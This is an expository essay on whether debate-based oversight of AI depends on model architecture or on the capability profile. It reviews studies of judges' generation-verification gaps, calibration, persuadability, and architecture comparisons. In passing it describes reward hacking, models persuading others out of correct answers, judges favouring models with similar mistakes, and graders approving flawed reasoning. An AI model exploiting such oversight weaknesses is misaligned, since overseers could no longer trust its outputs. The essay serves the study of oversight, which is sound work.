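# Whether alignment results depend on a model's architecture or on its capability profile

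## Architecture, training and capability profile

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Most of its experiments use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. Nearly all of these models share one architecture, the transformer, so a finding could depend on that architecture. It could instead depend on how companies train the models, or on what the trained models do well and badly, in which case it might also hold for systems with a different architecture.

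In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and training can reward whichever one the judge believes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models learned from such debates by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. According to the title, this reduced reward hacking, which is collecting reward by exploiting flaws in how it is assigned. If somebody builds a capable AI system that is not a transformer, should its developers expect debate training to work on it?

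An alignment experiment on today's models may succeed because of their architecture, their training recipe or their capability profile. *Architecture* is the design of the network's computation. A *training recipe* is the data, objectives and reinforcement learning that developers apply to a network of a given architecture. A *capability profile* is the finished system's pattern of separate skills and weaknesses, as distinct from its overall level of ability.

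In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) suspect that the usual methods of fine-tuning (further training of a model that already works) favour answering questions directly over judging debates, because benchmarks and user conversations consist mostly of direct questions. If they are right, a transformer may judge debates badly because of its fine-tuning rather than its architecture, and different fine-tuning could produce a better judge from the same architecture.

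### Three kinds of language model

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary transformer writes one token at a time, from left to right. Its central operation, attention, compares the current token with every token so far and gives each a weight. The output at position $i$ is the weighted average $y_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is the information stored for token $j$ and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to one. Because a transformer stores an entry for every token, it can refer back on page ninety to the exact wording of page one. However, *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory grows in proportion to the length of the text and computation grows with the square of that length. The paper still calls transformers the industry standard.

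A state-space model replaces the growing store with a fixed-size summary called the state. As each token arrives, the model fades the old state and adds a term computed from the new token. In Mamba-2, a version of the state-space model Mamba, the rule is $h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t$. Here $h_t$ is the state after token $t$, $x_t$ is the new input, $\gamma_t$ scales that input, and $B_t$ determines where in the state it goes. The factor $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token, sets how much of the old state the model keeps. Memory use stays constant however long the text is, but the model cannot recover information that the state has lost.

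Many large models now mix the two designs. According to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra alternates Mamba layers with attention layers. The designs are also more similar than they look. *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2024) rewrites attention, state-space models and older recurrent networks (which also carry a state forward from token to token) in a common form, though standard attention fits that form only if the state has infinitely many dimensions.

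Instead of writing tokens from left to right, a diffusion language model starts with a block of placeholder tokens and improves the whole block over several passes, somewhat as an image generator turns visual static into a picture. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), Google's announcement of one such model, compares the usual kind of model to a typewriter and Google's to a printing press. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common way to train a diffusion language model, which is to mask some tokens of a real text and have the network fill them in. It also describes a compromise in which the model writes blocks from left to right but uses diffusion inside each block.

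Whether a diffusion language model counts as a new architecture or a new training recipe is partly a matter of definition. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained both kinds of model on the same data, and both were transformers. In the diffusion model, each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, the network receives an extra input indicating how much of the text is masked, and the training objective is different. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind converted the finished transformer Gemma 4 into a diffusion model, keeping its backbone and using fewer than a tenth as many training tokens as the original had needed. The converted model can still write from left to right. Finding that an oversight method works on both Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma would therefore provide little evidence about models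 that are not transformers.

### What a capability profile contains

A single score poorly describes a system with uneven skills. *SkillEval* (2026) represents each model by a list of numbers, one per skill. It argues that the usual benchmark average hides differences between skills and can be distorted by a test's mix of easy and hard questions. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) separates the level of a profile from its shape, over eight dimensions that include language, social cognition and action planning. Two systems can therefore match in level or shape but differ in the other. Three features of the shape matter most for oversight.

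One is the *generation-verification gap*, which is a system's accuracy at judging answers minus its accuracy at producing them. Somebody who cannot recall an old neighbour's name may still pick it out of a list, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses the same comparison. Similarly, a language model might do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" The size of the gap may differ between tasks such as recalling a fact, solving a puzzle and writing a good sonnet. The gap can also be negative, when a system produces right answers more reliably than it recognises them.

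*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. This matters in debate because judges often state a probability instead of a verdict. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Under this rule, a judge who puts 70% on the wrong answer loses about 1.7 points, and one who puts 99% on it loses about 6.6. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their side, so in a training run with that rule, a judge's overconfidence would directly affect what the debaters learn.

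Another property is *persuadability*, or how far a judge's verdict changes with the advocate's skill when the facts stay the same. Two barristers might argue a case, then swap sides and argue it again before another jury of the same kind. If the better barrister wins both times, juries of that kind are highly persuadable. Suttle and Lillis (2026), who study language models as legal decision tools in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, stress that the opposite failing is just as real. A hearing serves no purpose if no argument can move the judge. A good judge responds to the quality of an argument and not to its delivery, which is harder to measure than overall responsiveness.

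Overall ability does not necessarily determine any of this. Suppose two systems both average 75% across a test of producing answers and a test of judging them right or wrong. The first produces the right answer 60% of the time and judges correctly 90% of the time, so its judging score is 30 points higher than its producing score. The second scores 90% at producing and 60% at judging, a gap of minus 30. As a judge of experts who know more than it does, the second system is only a little better than chance. Calibration can also differ from general ability. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) lists calibrated uncertainty among the things a model may do badly while it excels at algebra or code.

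### Debate, consultancy and interpretability

An *oversight protocol* is a procedure a weaker supervisor uses to judge a stronger system from its outputs. People need one when AI systems work on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. If human raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a remedy. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the agents are asked where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes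 only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow one line of attack and reply, rather than survey every destination and consideration. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues regard whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

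Experimenters need a comparison without an opponent to tell whether the opponent adds anything. The usual choice is *consultancy*, in which a single AI system is assigned the right or wrong answer by coin toss and argues for it while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the expert is dishonest half of the time and nobody contradicts it. A simpler baseline is to let the judge answer alone.

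Debate is meant for AI systems that are more capable than their human judges, and experimenters mostly have to imitate that situation. They commonly do so by pairing strong debaters with a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues use a stronger language model for the debaters and mostly weaker ones for the judge. Using models in place of human judges makes experiments cheaper and faster. The debaters may have more information, such as an article that the judge cannot see, or more skill, as when everyone sees the same mathematics problem but the debaters are better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues expect that superhuman AI will eventually differ from people in many capabilities at once, so they want experiments to cover more than hidden articles.

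*Interpretability* methods, which read or change a model's internal computation, address the same worry in another way. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) gives an example with two short stories. In the first, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the office, and the question is where the ball is. In the second, Alice is in the garden and the question is about a pen. The researchers run the model on the pen question and, at the last token of the prompt, replace the numbers entering one layer with those from the ball story. If the output shifts toward "office", the copied numbers already held the finished answer. If it shifts toward "garden", they held something like the name Alice, which later layers used to look up her location in the new story. The second story puts the kitchen on the line where the first had the office, so a shift toward "kitchen" would mean that the numbers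 held only a pointer to a position in the text.

The test works on transformers and on hybrids with Mamba-style layers. But the person running it has to know three things that a debate judge doesn't need to know: that the network has layers, what passes between them, and which layers use attention.

That contrast matters to people who choose research projects as a *hedge*, meaning research done now because it should keep some value if future AI has a different design. Each hedge protects against a particular change, so a method that still works on a new architecture may fail when the capability profile changes. Oversight protocols and interpretability seem likely to differ in which of these changes they can withstand.

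### The argument and the case against it

The argument under examination starts from the protocols' rules, which are defined in terms of questions, statements and verdicts and don't specify any kind of network. Irving and colleagues state that debate "does not restrict the structure of the agents". In their first experiment, the debaters revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that was a small image classifier. Michael and colleagues ran their protocol with people in every role.

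The protocols require certain kinds of skill, which researchers also describe in terms of capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the idea that debate helps a judge only above some minimum level of capability. When Michael and colleagues discuss why GPT-4 might make a poorer debater than a person, they suggest that it may lack human-level skill at argument and deception, or that their prompt failed to bring that skill out, and they do not cite its transformer architecture as a reason.

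The rest of the argument is inference, and none of these works makes it in full. If success depends on how well the judge checks answers, how reliable its confidence is and what sways it, and if these features can vary within any architecture, then results should carry over to a new architecture with a similar profile. They could also fail to carry over to the next transformer if its profile is different.

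Architecture may still matter, though, because it can shape the capability profile. Lahoti and colleagues note that many earlier relatives of Mamba could not, because of their design, do state tracking, which includes telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They fixed this by changing the rule that updates the state. The result is still a state-space model, so "architecture" may be too coarse a word for the cause. The generation-verification gap may also depend partly on design. Davidson and colleagues think it plausible that the gap in language models is partly due to the way they generate text: checking an answer takes a single choice between true and false, while producing one takes a chain of choices, and the difficulty grows with each. A diffusion model, which can revise its tokens together, might then have a gap of a different size, though the size of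 the difference can't be inferred from their argument.

The two views are compatible if architecture affects the success of debate only through the capability profile. Developers could then measure the new system's profile and ignore the rest. But architecture might also have effects that the profile misses. For example, a state-space judge might match a transformer judge on all three features in short debates, yet lose the exact wording of the opening speech in a long one. A defender of the argument could reply that memory for long texts belongs in the profile too. Adding one or two features this way is reasonable, but if every difference between architectures is added to the profile, the claim that only the profile matters can never be proved wrong and does not help anyone assess an unfamiliar system. To be useful, the claim needs a short list of features, fixed in advance, that predicts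 where debate will work.

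## Why results from transformers alone cannot show what depends on the transformer

Experiments on transformers alone cannot show that a result depends on the transformer architecture. If researchers test debate on a handful of language models, all of them transformers, and find that it helps the judge, this does not justify concluding that debate helps because of something about transformers, or expecting it to fail on other architectures.

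Experiments that test debate only on transformers cannot show whether its success depends on the architecture. That would require comparing how well debate works with transformers and with other models, and these experiments include no other models. Similarly, a drug trial in which every patient is Norwegian cannot show whether nationality affects how well the drug works. For the same reason, transformer experiments alone do not support the expectation that debate will carry over to new architectures.

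Experiments on transformers alone are more informative when their results differ. Suppose debate reliably helps one transformer judge and misleads another. Being a transformer is then not sufficient for debate to help, though it could still be necessary. Something else that varied, such as the judges' training, size or skills, must have caused the different results.

It helps to write down what might cause what. Architecture $A$ and training recipe $T$ together shape the capability profile $P$, and the result $R$ of an experiment may depend on the profile and also on the architecture itself:

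$$P = g(A, T), \qquad R = f(A, P).$$

The *direct effect* of architecture is the change in the result when the architecture changes from $a$ to $a'$ and the profile $p$ stays fixed, or $f(a', p) - f(a, p)$. The *indirect effect* is the change in the result that occurs because the new architecture alters the profile. If debate results depend on architecture only through the profile, the direct effect is zero.

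### A two-by-two example

A critic is a model that points out errors in an answer to help a judge assess it. The critic's edge is its accuracy at spotting errors minus the judge's. The numbers below are invented and show how many percentage points the critic adds to the judge's accuracy when the two share an architecture.

| Critic's edge over the judge | Transformers | State-space models |
|---|---|---|
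| 5 points | +2 | +1 |
| 25 points | +12 | +11 |

Experiments on transformers can fill in only the transformer column of the table, where a larger edge raises the benefit by 10 points. The direct effect of architecture, a loss of 1 point, is the difference between columns in either row.

Now suppose that state-space models, trained in the usual way, end up with the small edge and transformers with the large one. A researcher who tests one pair of each finds a benefit of 12 points for transformers and 1 point for state-space models. Of the 11-point difference, 10 points come from the smaller edge and 1 comes directly from the architecture. A researcher who never measured the edge might abandon state-space critics, even though training a better critic would recover most of the difference.

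The state-space column could also have contained +2 and +3. The critic's edge would then hardly matter for state-space models, and the direct effect would be zero at the small edge and a loss of 9 points at the large one. The transformer column is the same in both versions, so no number of further transformer experiments could show which one is correct.

Comparing across a row is difficult in practice because researchers might have to train a state-space critic for longer or on different data to give it a 25-point edge. If that training also made its criticisms clearer, the comparison would wrongly attribute the clearer writing to architecture. A safer design would train each architecture in several ways and measure the edge each time.

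### Matched comparisons of transformers and state-space models

Researchers have made comparisons of this kind for ordinary skills, and one skill in particular differs for a reason that lies in the design. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved what a state-space model's fixed-size memory implies for copying. A memory of $b$ bits can be in at most $2^b$ different states, so after reading a text the model can produce at most $2^b$ different copies. There are $D^L$ possible strings of length $L$ from an alphabet of $D$ symbols. When the strings are random, the model's error rate is therefore at least

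$$1 - \frac{2^b}{D^L}.$$

Storing a random string of 300 letters takes about 1,410 bits, so a model with much less memory than that will almost always copy it incorrectly. By contrast, the paper constructs a small transformer that copies very long random strings with few errors.

The theorem alone does not explain how real models behave, because their memories are fairly large. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens. So they also compared two families of models trained on the same text, the Pythia transformers and the Mamba state-space models. Given a phone book of at least 70 entries and a name to look up, the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) did better than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text in general and had room for the phone book, but they had not learned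 to keep its information in a usable form.

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison at a larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained transformers and state-space models of about 8 billion parameters on the same data with the same settings. The transformer looked up phone numbers almost perfectly in texts of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest it had seen in training. The state-space models began to fail at about 500 tokens, though their wrong answers often shared several digits with the right one. Tripling the training data did not fix this.

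More training did nearly close another gap. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the state-space model Mamba-2 scored 17 points below the transformer after 1.1 trillion tokens of training, but only 1.4 points below after 3.5 trillion. The shorter-trained Mamba-2 had apparently already learned the material, because it scored about the same as the shorter-trained transformer when the researchers removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer's text. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that state-space models have trouble linking their knowledge of each option to a single letter. A debate judge that has to name debater A or debater B may have similar trouble, and a poorly chosen answer format could then be mistaken for poor judgment.

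For most other skills, architecture seems to matter less than data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 snapshots of models during training to test how well a model's error at predicting general text forecasts its error on question-answering tests. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially, while switching from the transformer Llama to Mamba barely moved it. However, their tests were mostly short questions, and they scored each model by the probability it gave to the text of the right answer. This format does not test recall from long texts, and it is close to the one in which Waleffe and colleagues also found no gap. The two papers are therefore compatible, because architecture may hardly affect average skill but still have a large effect on one skill that the average leaves out.

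### What this means for a judge with a long transcript

If recall counts as part of the profile, a state-space judge that fails to recall the wording of an opening speech is an example of an indirect effect. The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's legal experiments could write up to 300 words each, and 500 tokens is fewer than 400 words of ordinary English. Even one short argument per side might therefore be hard for such a judge to recall.

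A phone book is an unusually hard test, though. Ordinary prose is easier to compress into a fixed memory because it is partly predictable, and Jelassi and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a passage hurt Mamba's copying more than the transformers'. The order of the material also matters. When the search term came before the text in one of their tasks, small state-space models did as well as the best transformer, presumably because they could ignore everything that didn't match. Waleffe and colleagues tried the same with the phone book, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Putting the disputed claim at the top of the transcript would be an easy precaution.

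Some hybrid models recall well, which weakens the case for assuming that every model other than a pure transformer has poor recall. Waleffe and colleagues also built a 56-layer model with only 4 attention layers and 24 Mamba-2 layers. It beat their transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. A version trained further on long texts looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens, though their long-text hybrids still struggled with three tests that required combining several documents. *Jamba* (2024) likewise reports that a mixture of attention and Mamba layers outperformed either kind alone, at 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. A judge built on a hybrid such as Nemotron 3 Ultra might need no special precautions for long transcripts, but a developer should test its recall instead of inferring it from its layer types.

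### "Reasoning architecture"

Loose wording can produce the same mistake as a flawed experiment. Suttle and Lillis write in their review of earlier work that "reasoning architecture" predicts how persuasive a model is and how easily others persuade it. They cite *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which seven language models tried to talk each other out of correct answers. A reader might take this as evidence that architecture affects persuasion.

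The experiment doesn't test whether its results depend on the transformer. The five models with public weights are all transformers. Some of the seven models are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. Because this reasoning comes from training, any architecture that generates text can in principle learn it. Three of the seven let the user switch the reasoning off. These provide the cleanest comparison because both modes use the same network, with the same architecture and training, and differ only in a setting at the time of use.

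When a model thought before answering, other models talked it out of a correct answer less often. The reduction averaged 3.4 percentage points when the persuader's messages contained only its finished argument and 10.4 points when they also included its thinking. Including that thinking made persuaders 21 points more successful on average.

Good reasoning explains only part of that gain. In a follow-up with one persuader and one target, the argument succeeded 46% of the time alone and 66% of the time with its thinking. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thinking with an equally long string of random tokens, the success rate was 62%. With the conclusion repeated over and over, it was 71%. With thinking from a different model, it fell to 32%, so content did matter, at least when it clashed with the argument.

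Attention weights do not show that this weakness for length comes from the transformer architecture. Zhao and colleagues found that, in the target model's last layer, each token of the conclusion received about 20 times as much attention as each token of the explanation. But anything a transformer does will leave some trace in its attention weights, and a model without attention might be just as vulnerable to long messages. Zhao and colleagues also caution that attention is not causal evidence. Giving the random-token messages to a Mamba model would be a more direct test.

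### Can a short profile do the work?

For ordinary abilities, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, came close to providing the short, predictive list of skills that the profile view needs. They looked for weighted combinations of standard test scores that captured most of the differences among 77 models from 21 families. One combination, which roughly measured general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and adding one for reasoning and one for programming brought the total to about 97%.

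They then used these three numbers to predict performance on other tasks:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^\top S_m + \alpha.$$

Here $S_m$ is the short profile of model $m$, $C_m$ is the computation spent on training it, and $E_m$ is its error rate on the new task, which $\sigma^{-1}$ converts to an unbounded scale. The subscript $f$ stands for the model's family and appears only in the equation for the profile. Families may therefore differ in how efficiently they turn computation into skill, but once the profile is known, knowing the family does not improve the prediction of the error rate. This second condition is the claim of no direct effect, with family in place of architecture.

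The predictions held up well. Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to weaker models and forecast the results of stronger ones, including GPT-4's performance as an agent. They also published forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The profile had three numbers and was fixed beforehand, so it could easily have failed these tests.

The original 21 families are all transformers, so the evidence has the limitation this section began with. The 20 later models include the hybrid Jamba, but one hybrid is little evidence. The standard tests also don't measure calibration, persuadability or the generation-verification gap. The 97% figure may overstate how well the short profile describes a model. The sample ranges from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and general strength is bound to account for most of the variation across such a range. Differences that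 matter for a debate judge could be hidden in the remaining 3% or in untested skills.

To hold the capability profile fixed, two architectures need to match only on the skills that affect the result, so the profile view survives the objection that they will never match on every skill. A judge's ability to write sonnets, for example, can vary if it has no bearing on the verdict. But deciding what counts as a match is harder than comparing accuracy scores, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) shows. Two models that each answer half of the questions correctly may fail on the same half or on opposite halves.

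Goel and colleagues measure such overlap after allowing for chance. In the simpler measure that they build on, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated, and the similarity is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two models with 90% accuracy would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, $k$ is 0.5. The refined version also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly.

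The researchers then had nine language models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. A judge's usefulness may therefore depend on which model it is judging, which a list of its own skills would not show. The overlap in mistakes can be measured from answers alone, for any pair of architectures. Mixing architectures might even help, if a judge with a different architecture made different mistakes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would when both models learn from the same data, though models with similar average scores can still make different mistakes.

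The strongest practical objection is that architecture still matters if it affects results indirectly, through the capability profile. People deciding which oversight research to fund today cannot measure the profile of a system that nobody has built. If state-space models tend to forget exact wording, that is a reason to worry about long debates, whether the effect is direct or indirect. In the invented example, the right forecast for a typical state-space pair is a benefit of 1 point, even though most of the shortfall is indirect.

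Architecture deserves some weight in forecasts, but how much depends on how stable its effects on skills are, and the record so far is mixed. More training closed most of the gap between state-space models and transformers on MMLU, and adding a few attention layers fixed the failure at looking up numbers in phone books. A 2024 forecast that state-space models would make forgetful judges would already be unreliable for the hybrids that companies now build. Once a system exists, its developers can measure its skills, so knowing its architecture helps only in predicting its direct effect on alignment results. Estimating that effect would require running the same debates with judges of both kinds. Waleffe and colleagues have released matched models that could be a start, but these score only about 50% on a test where guessing earns 25%, so they would make weak judges.

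## Models that check answers better or worse than they produce them

A supervisor can oversee a stronger system only if it can judge answers that it could not have produced. A supervisor that checks each answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results will reject every right answer on problems it always gets wrong, so it fails where it needs the stronger system's help. Debate tries to make checking easier by narrowing what the supervisor has to decide, but the supervisor still has to get the narrower question right.

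Some oversight methods rely on models checking answers better than they produce them, and these methods might fail on other architectures if that advantage came from the transformer architecture. Experiments so far suggest that this advantage depends heavily on the task and the training data, though nobody seems to have measured it directly in a model that isn't a transformer.

### Facts, problems and taste

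Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap. The *factual* gap, between recognising a fact and recalling it, depends on how often the fact appeared in training. A few mentions may be enough for a model to recognise a fact but not to recall it.

The *computational* gap between producing an answer and checking it depends on the difficulty of the problem. Filling in a large Sudoku grid usually takes much more work than checking a completed one, whoever does it. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the similar example of a maze, where following a proposed path is easier than finding one.

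The *aesthetic* gap concerns taste. People can recognise that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write like him, and Davidson and colleagues note that language models can rate a stronger model's writing above their own even when they can't write as well. This gap is the hardest to study because there are no correct answers to check against, and the skill probably draws on training data too scattered to trace.

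None of these gaps is part of the definition of a transformer, and people show all three. The computational gap depends least on architecture because it comes from the problem itself. But a system benefits from it only if it uses the easier method to check answers. For example, a model that checks a path through a maze by solving the maze again gains nothing from having the path.

A model's design could affect how well it checks answers compared with how well it produces them. The energy-based models in the maze paper learn to score candidate answers, and they produce an answer by adjusting a candidate to improve its score. Because these models rely on checking to produce answers, they might be less likely to produce well and check badly. They are still transformers, so any such benefit would come from the training objective and the way they generate answers, not from replacing the transformer.

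### How the gap opens and closes for facts

Davidson and colleagues measure production by $U_G$, the average probability that a model gives the right answer. To measure checking, they imagine a user who proposes an answer that is wrong with probability $\alpha$. If the model accepts right answers with probability $a$ and rejects wrong ones with probability $r$, its score is

$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,r.$$

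A model that accepts every proposed answer scores 0.9 when only a tenth of them are wrong. The researchers therefore also calculate a corrected score by subtracting what a model would score if it always gave the more likely verdict. Half of the proposed answers in their experiments are wrong, so they subtract 0.5. The score also depends on which wrong answers are proposed, because "banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

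Counting how often a model has seen a real fact is difficult, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, with ten sentences expressing each. They fine-tuned a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters, on only these sentences and never on questions. During training, they asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether right and wrong answers were correct. They phrased the checking questions both ways ("is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?") so that a tendency to say yes would not help.

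In the first phase, every model learned to check the facts before it learned to produce them, even though a theorem links a model's rate of generating errors to its rate of misclassifying statements. At one stage, models checked facts with accuracy well above chance while producing almost no right answers. Further training usually closed this gap, but it stayed open throughout training in the smaller Phi-4 model. One could not tell when the gap opened or closed from the usual measure of training progress, the error at predicting the training text.

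In the second phase, the models trained further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. They quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts. Their ability to check those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in the larger models and in those that had trained on the facts for longer.

In the third phase, the researchers rewrote the original sentences with new answers. The models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct, presumably because the researchers had included no sentence stating that the old answer was now wrong. Such a model would be little help as the judge of a debate about whether a fact had changed, since it would accept both sides' answers.

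Davidson and colleagues could not control the training data of commercial models, so they chose real facts that get different amounts of coverage: S&P 500 closing values, NBA game scores, and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The pattern was similar. Models could neither produce nor check the most obscure facts, could check but not produce those with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for recent, well-covered ones. The table gives averages over the three subjects, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

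| Model | Produces the right answer | Judges answers correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | +18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | +31 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | +28 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | +33 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | +39 |

GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap between checking and answering accuracy, but it is also the worst checker. It refused most of the harder questions and got none right, and its verdicts were less accurate than coin tosses. Part of every gap in the table arises because guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on a question such as "What was the final score?" Someone choosing a judge should therefore consider its checking accuracy first and the gap second.

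A model with poor recall can still be very useful for checking answers. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. GPT 5.4 recalled scores from that period only half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if Alice and Bob each ask it to check their own score, it will accept only Alice's 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. The calculation assumes that the two verdicts are independent, which may be too optimistic if the model is unsure about the whole game.

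More reasoning did not close the gap. Raising GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium mostly made it more likely to accept statements, whether they were right or wrong. It accepted 91% of right statements, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of wrong ones, down from 54%.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the remaining failures are "unlikely to be fundamental to transformers". Their evidence partly supports this. The gap nearly disappears in transformers that have seen a fact often enough, so being a transformer is not sufficient to cause it. But all four model families in the controlled experiment are transformers, differing in details such as the number of layers and the range of attention, so it remains open whether a state-space model would also learn to recognise facts before recalling them.

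### Right answers with flawed reasoning

A debate judge has to decide both whether a conclusion is true and whether the argument supports it. Some models are far worse at judging the argument than at reaching the right conclusion themselves. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* with 1,001 mathematics solutions that reached the right answer but contained bad reasoning.

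Sun and colleagues started with correct solutions to school and competition problems and damaged each in one of four ways. They removed a necessary fact from the question, put the steps in random order, deleted an essential step, or had a language model replace the argument with a circular one. They then checked every item by hand. Graders gave each solution 0 to 3 points, and the researchers counted any score below 3 on a flawed solution as correct. The instructions included six graded examples, one of which lost two points for out-of-order steps.

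All nine reasoning models tested solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded well when a solution's reasoning and answer were both right or both wrong, recognising at least 90.5% of the former and 97.4% of the latter. When the reasoning was flawed but the answer was right, grading accuracy ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The models caught most circular arguments but did badly when a step was missing.

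The models could judge answers well but were worse at judging reasoning than at producing answers, so this is not quite a negative generation-verification gap in the usual sense. That comparison may matter more for oversight, since debate adds little when the judge can already answer the question.

Sun and colleagues gave a similar test to 195 people in the United States, using only problems based on the easier, school-level set. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems and judged 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly, a gap of about 6 points. They spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more when grading flawed solutions than when solving problems. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean more accurate grading. Claude Fable 5 had a gap of at least 11 points but graded more accurately than the average participant, on a set that included harder problems.

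One of the flawed solutions concerns Henry, who makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far does he travel between the stops? The correct calculation is $60 - 20 - 15 = 25$ miles. The flawed solution calculates that $60 - 20 = 40$ miles remain after the first stop, then goes straight to the answer of 25 miles.

The student's solution never uses the 15 miles between the second stop and the end. If that distance had been 10 miles, the right answer would have been 30, but every step before the conclusion would have been the same, so the steps do not establish the answer. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission but gave full marks, on the assumption that the student had subtracted the 15 miles without writing it down.

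Some teachers would do the same, and the human participants were close to chance on missing steps. Another example is also debatable. In a problem about 60 toy vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks, the flawed solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to declare there are 20 trucks. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student had not written. But the solution states that 20 and its double make 60, which confirms the answer without deriving it. Some of the models' poor results may therefore reflect leniency rather than an inability to follow an argument. Leniency would still be a problem in a judge that is supposed to penalise unsupported claims.

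### Why models approve of bad reasoning

Sun and colleagues attribute many of the failures to *answer confirmation bias*. A model works out the answer, sees that the solution reaches the same one, and then overlooks or excuses the solution's flaws. Like the judge at the start of this section, the model checks by solving the problem itself, but here it can solve the problem, and getting the answer right misleads it.

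The models' written reasoning fits this account. A language model sorted the reasoning into categories and found many cases in which the grader solved the problem independently or invented a justification for a bad step. The invented justifications mostly disappeared when the final answer was wrong. However, the sorting agreed with human labels only about 74% of the time, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

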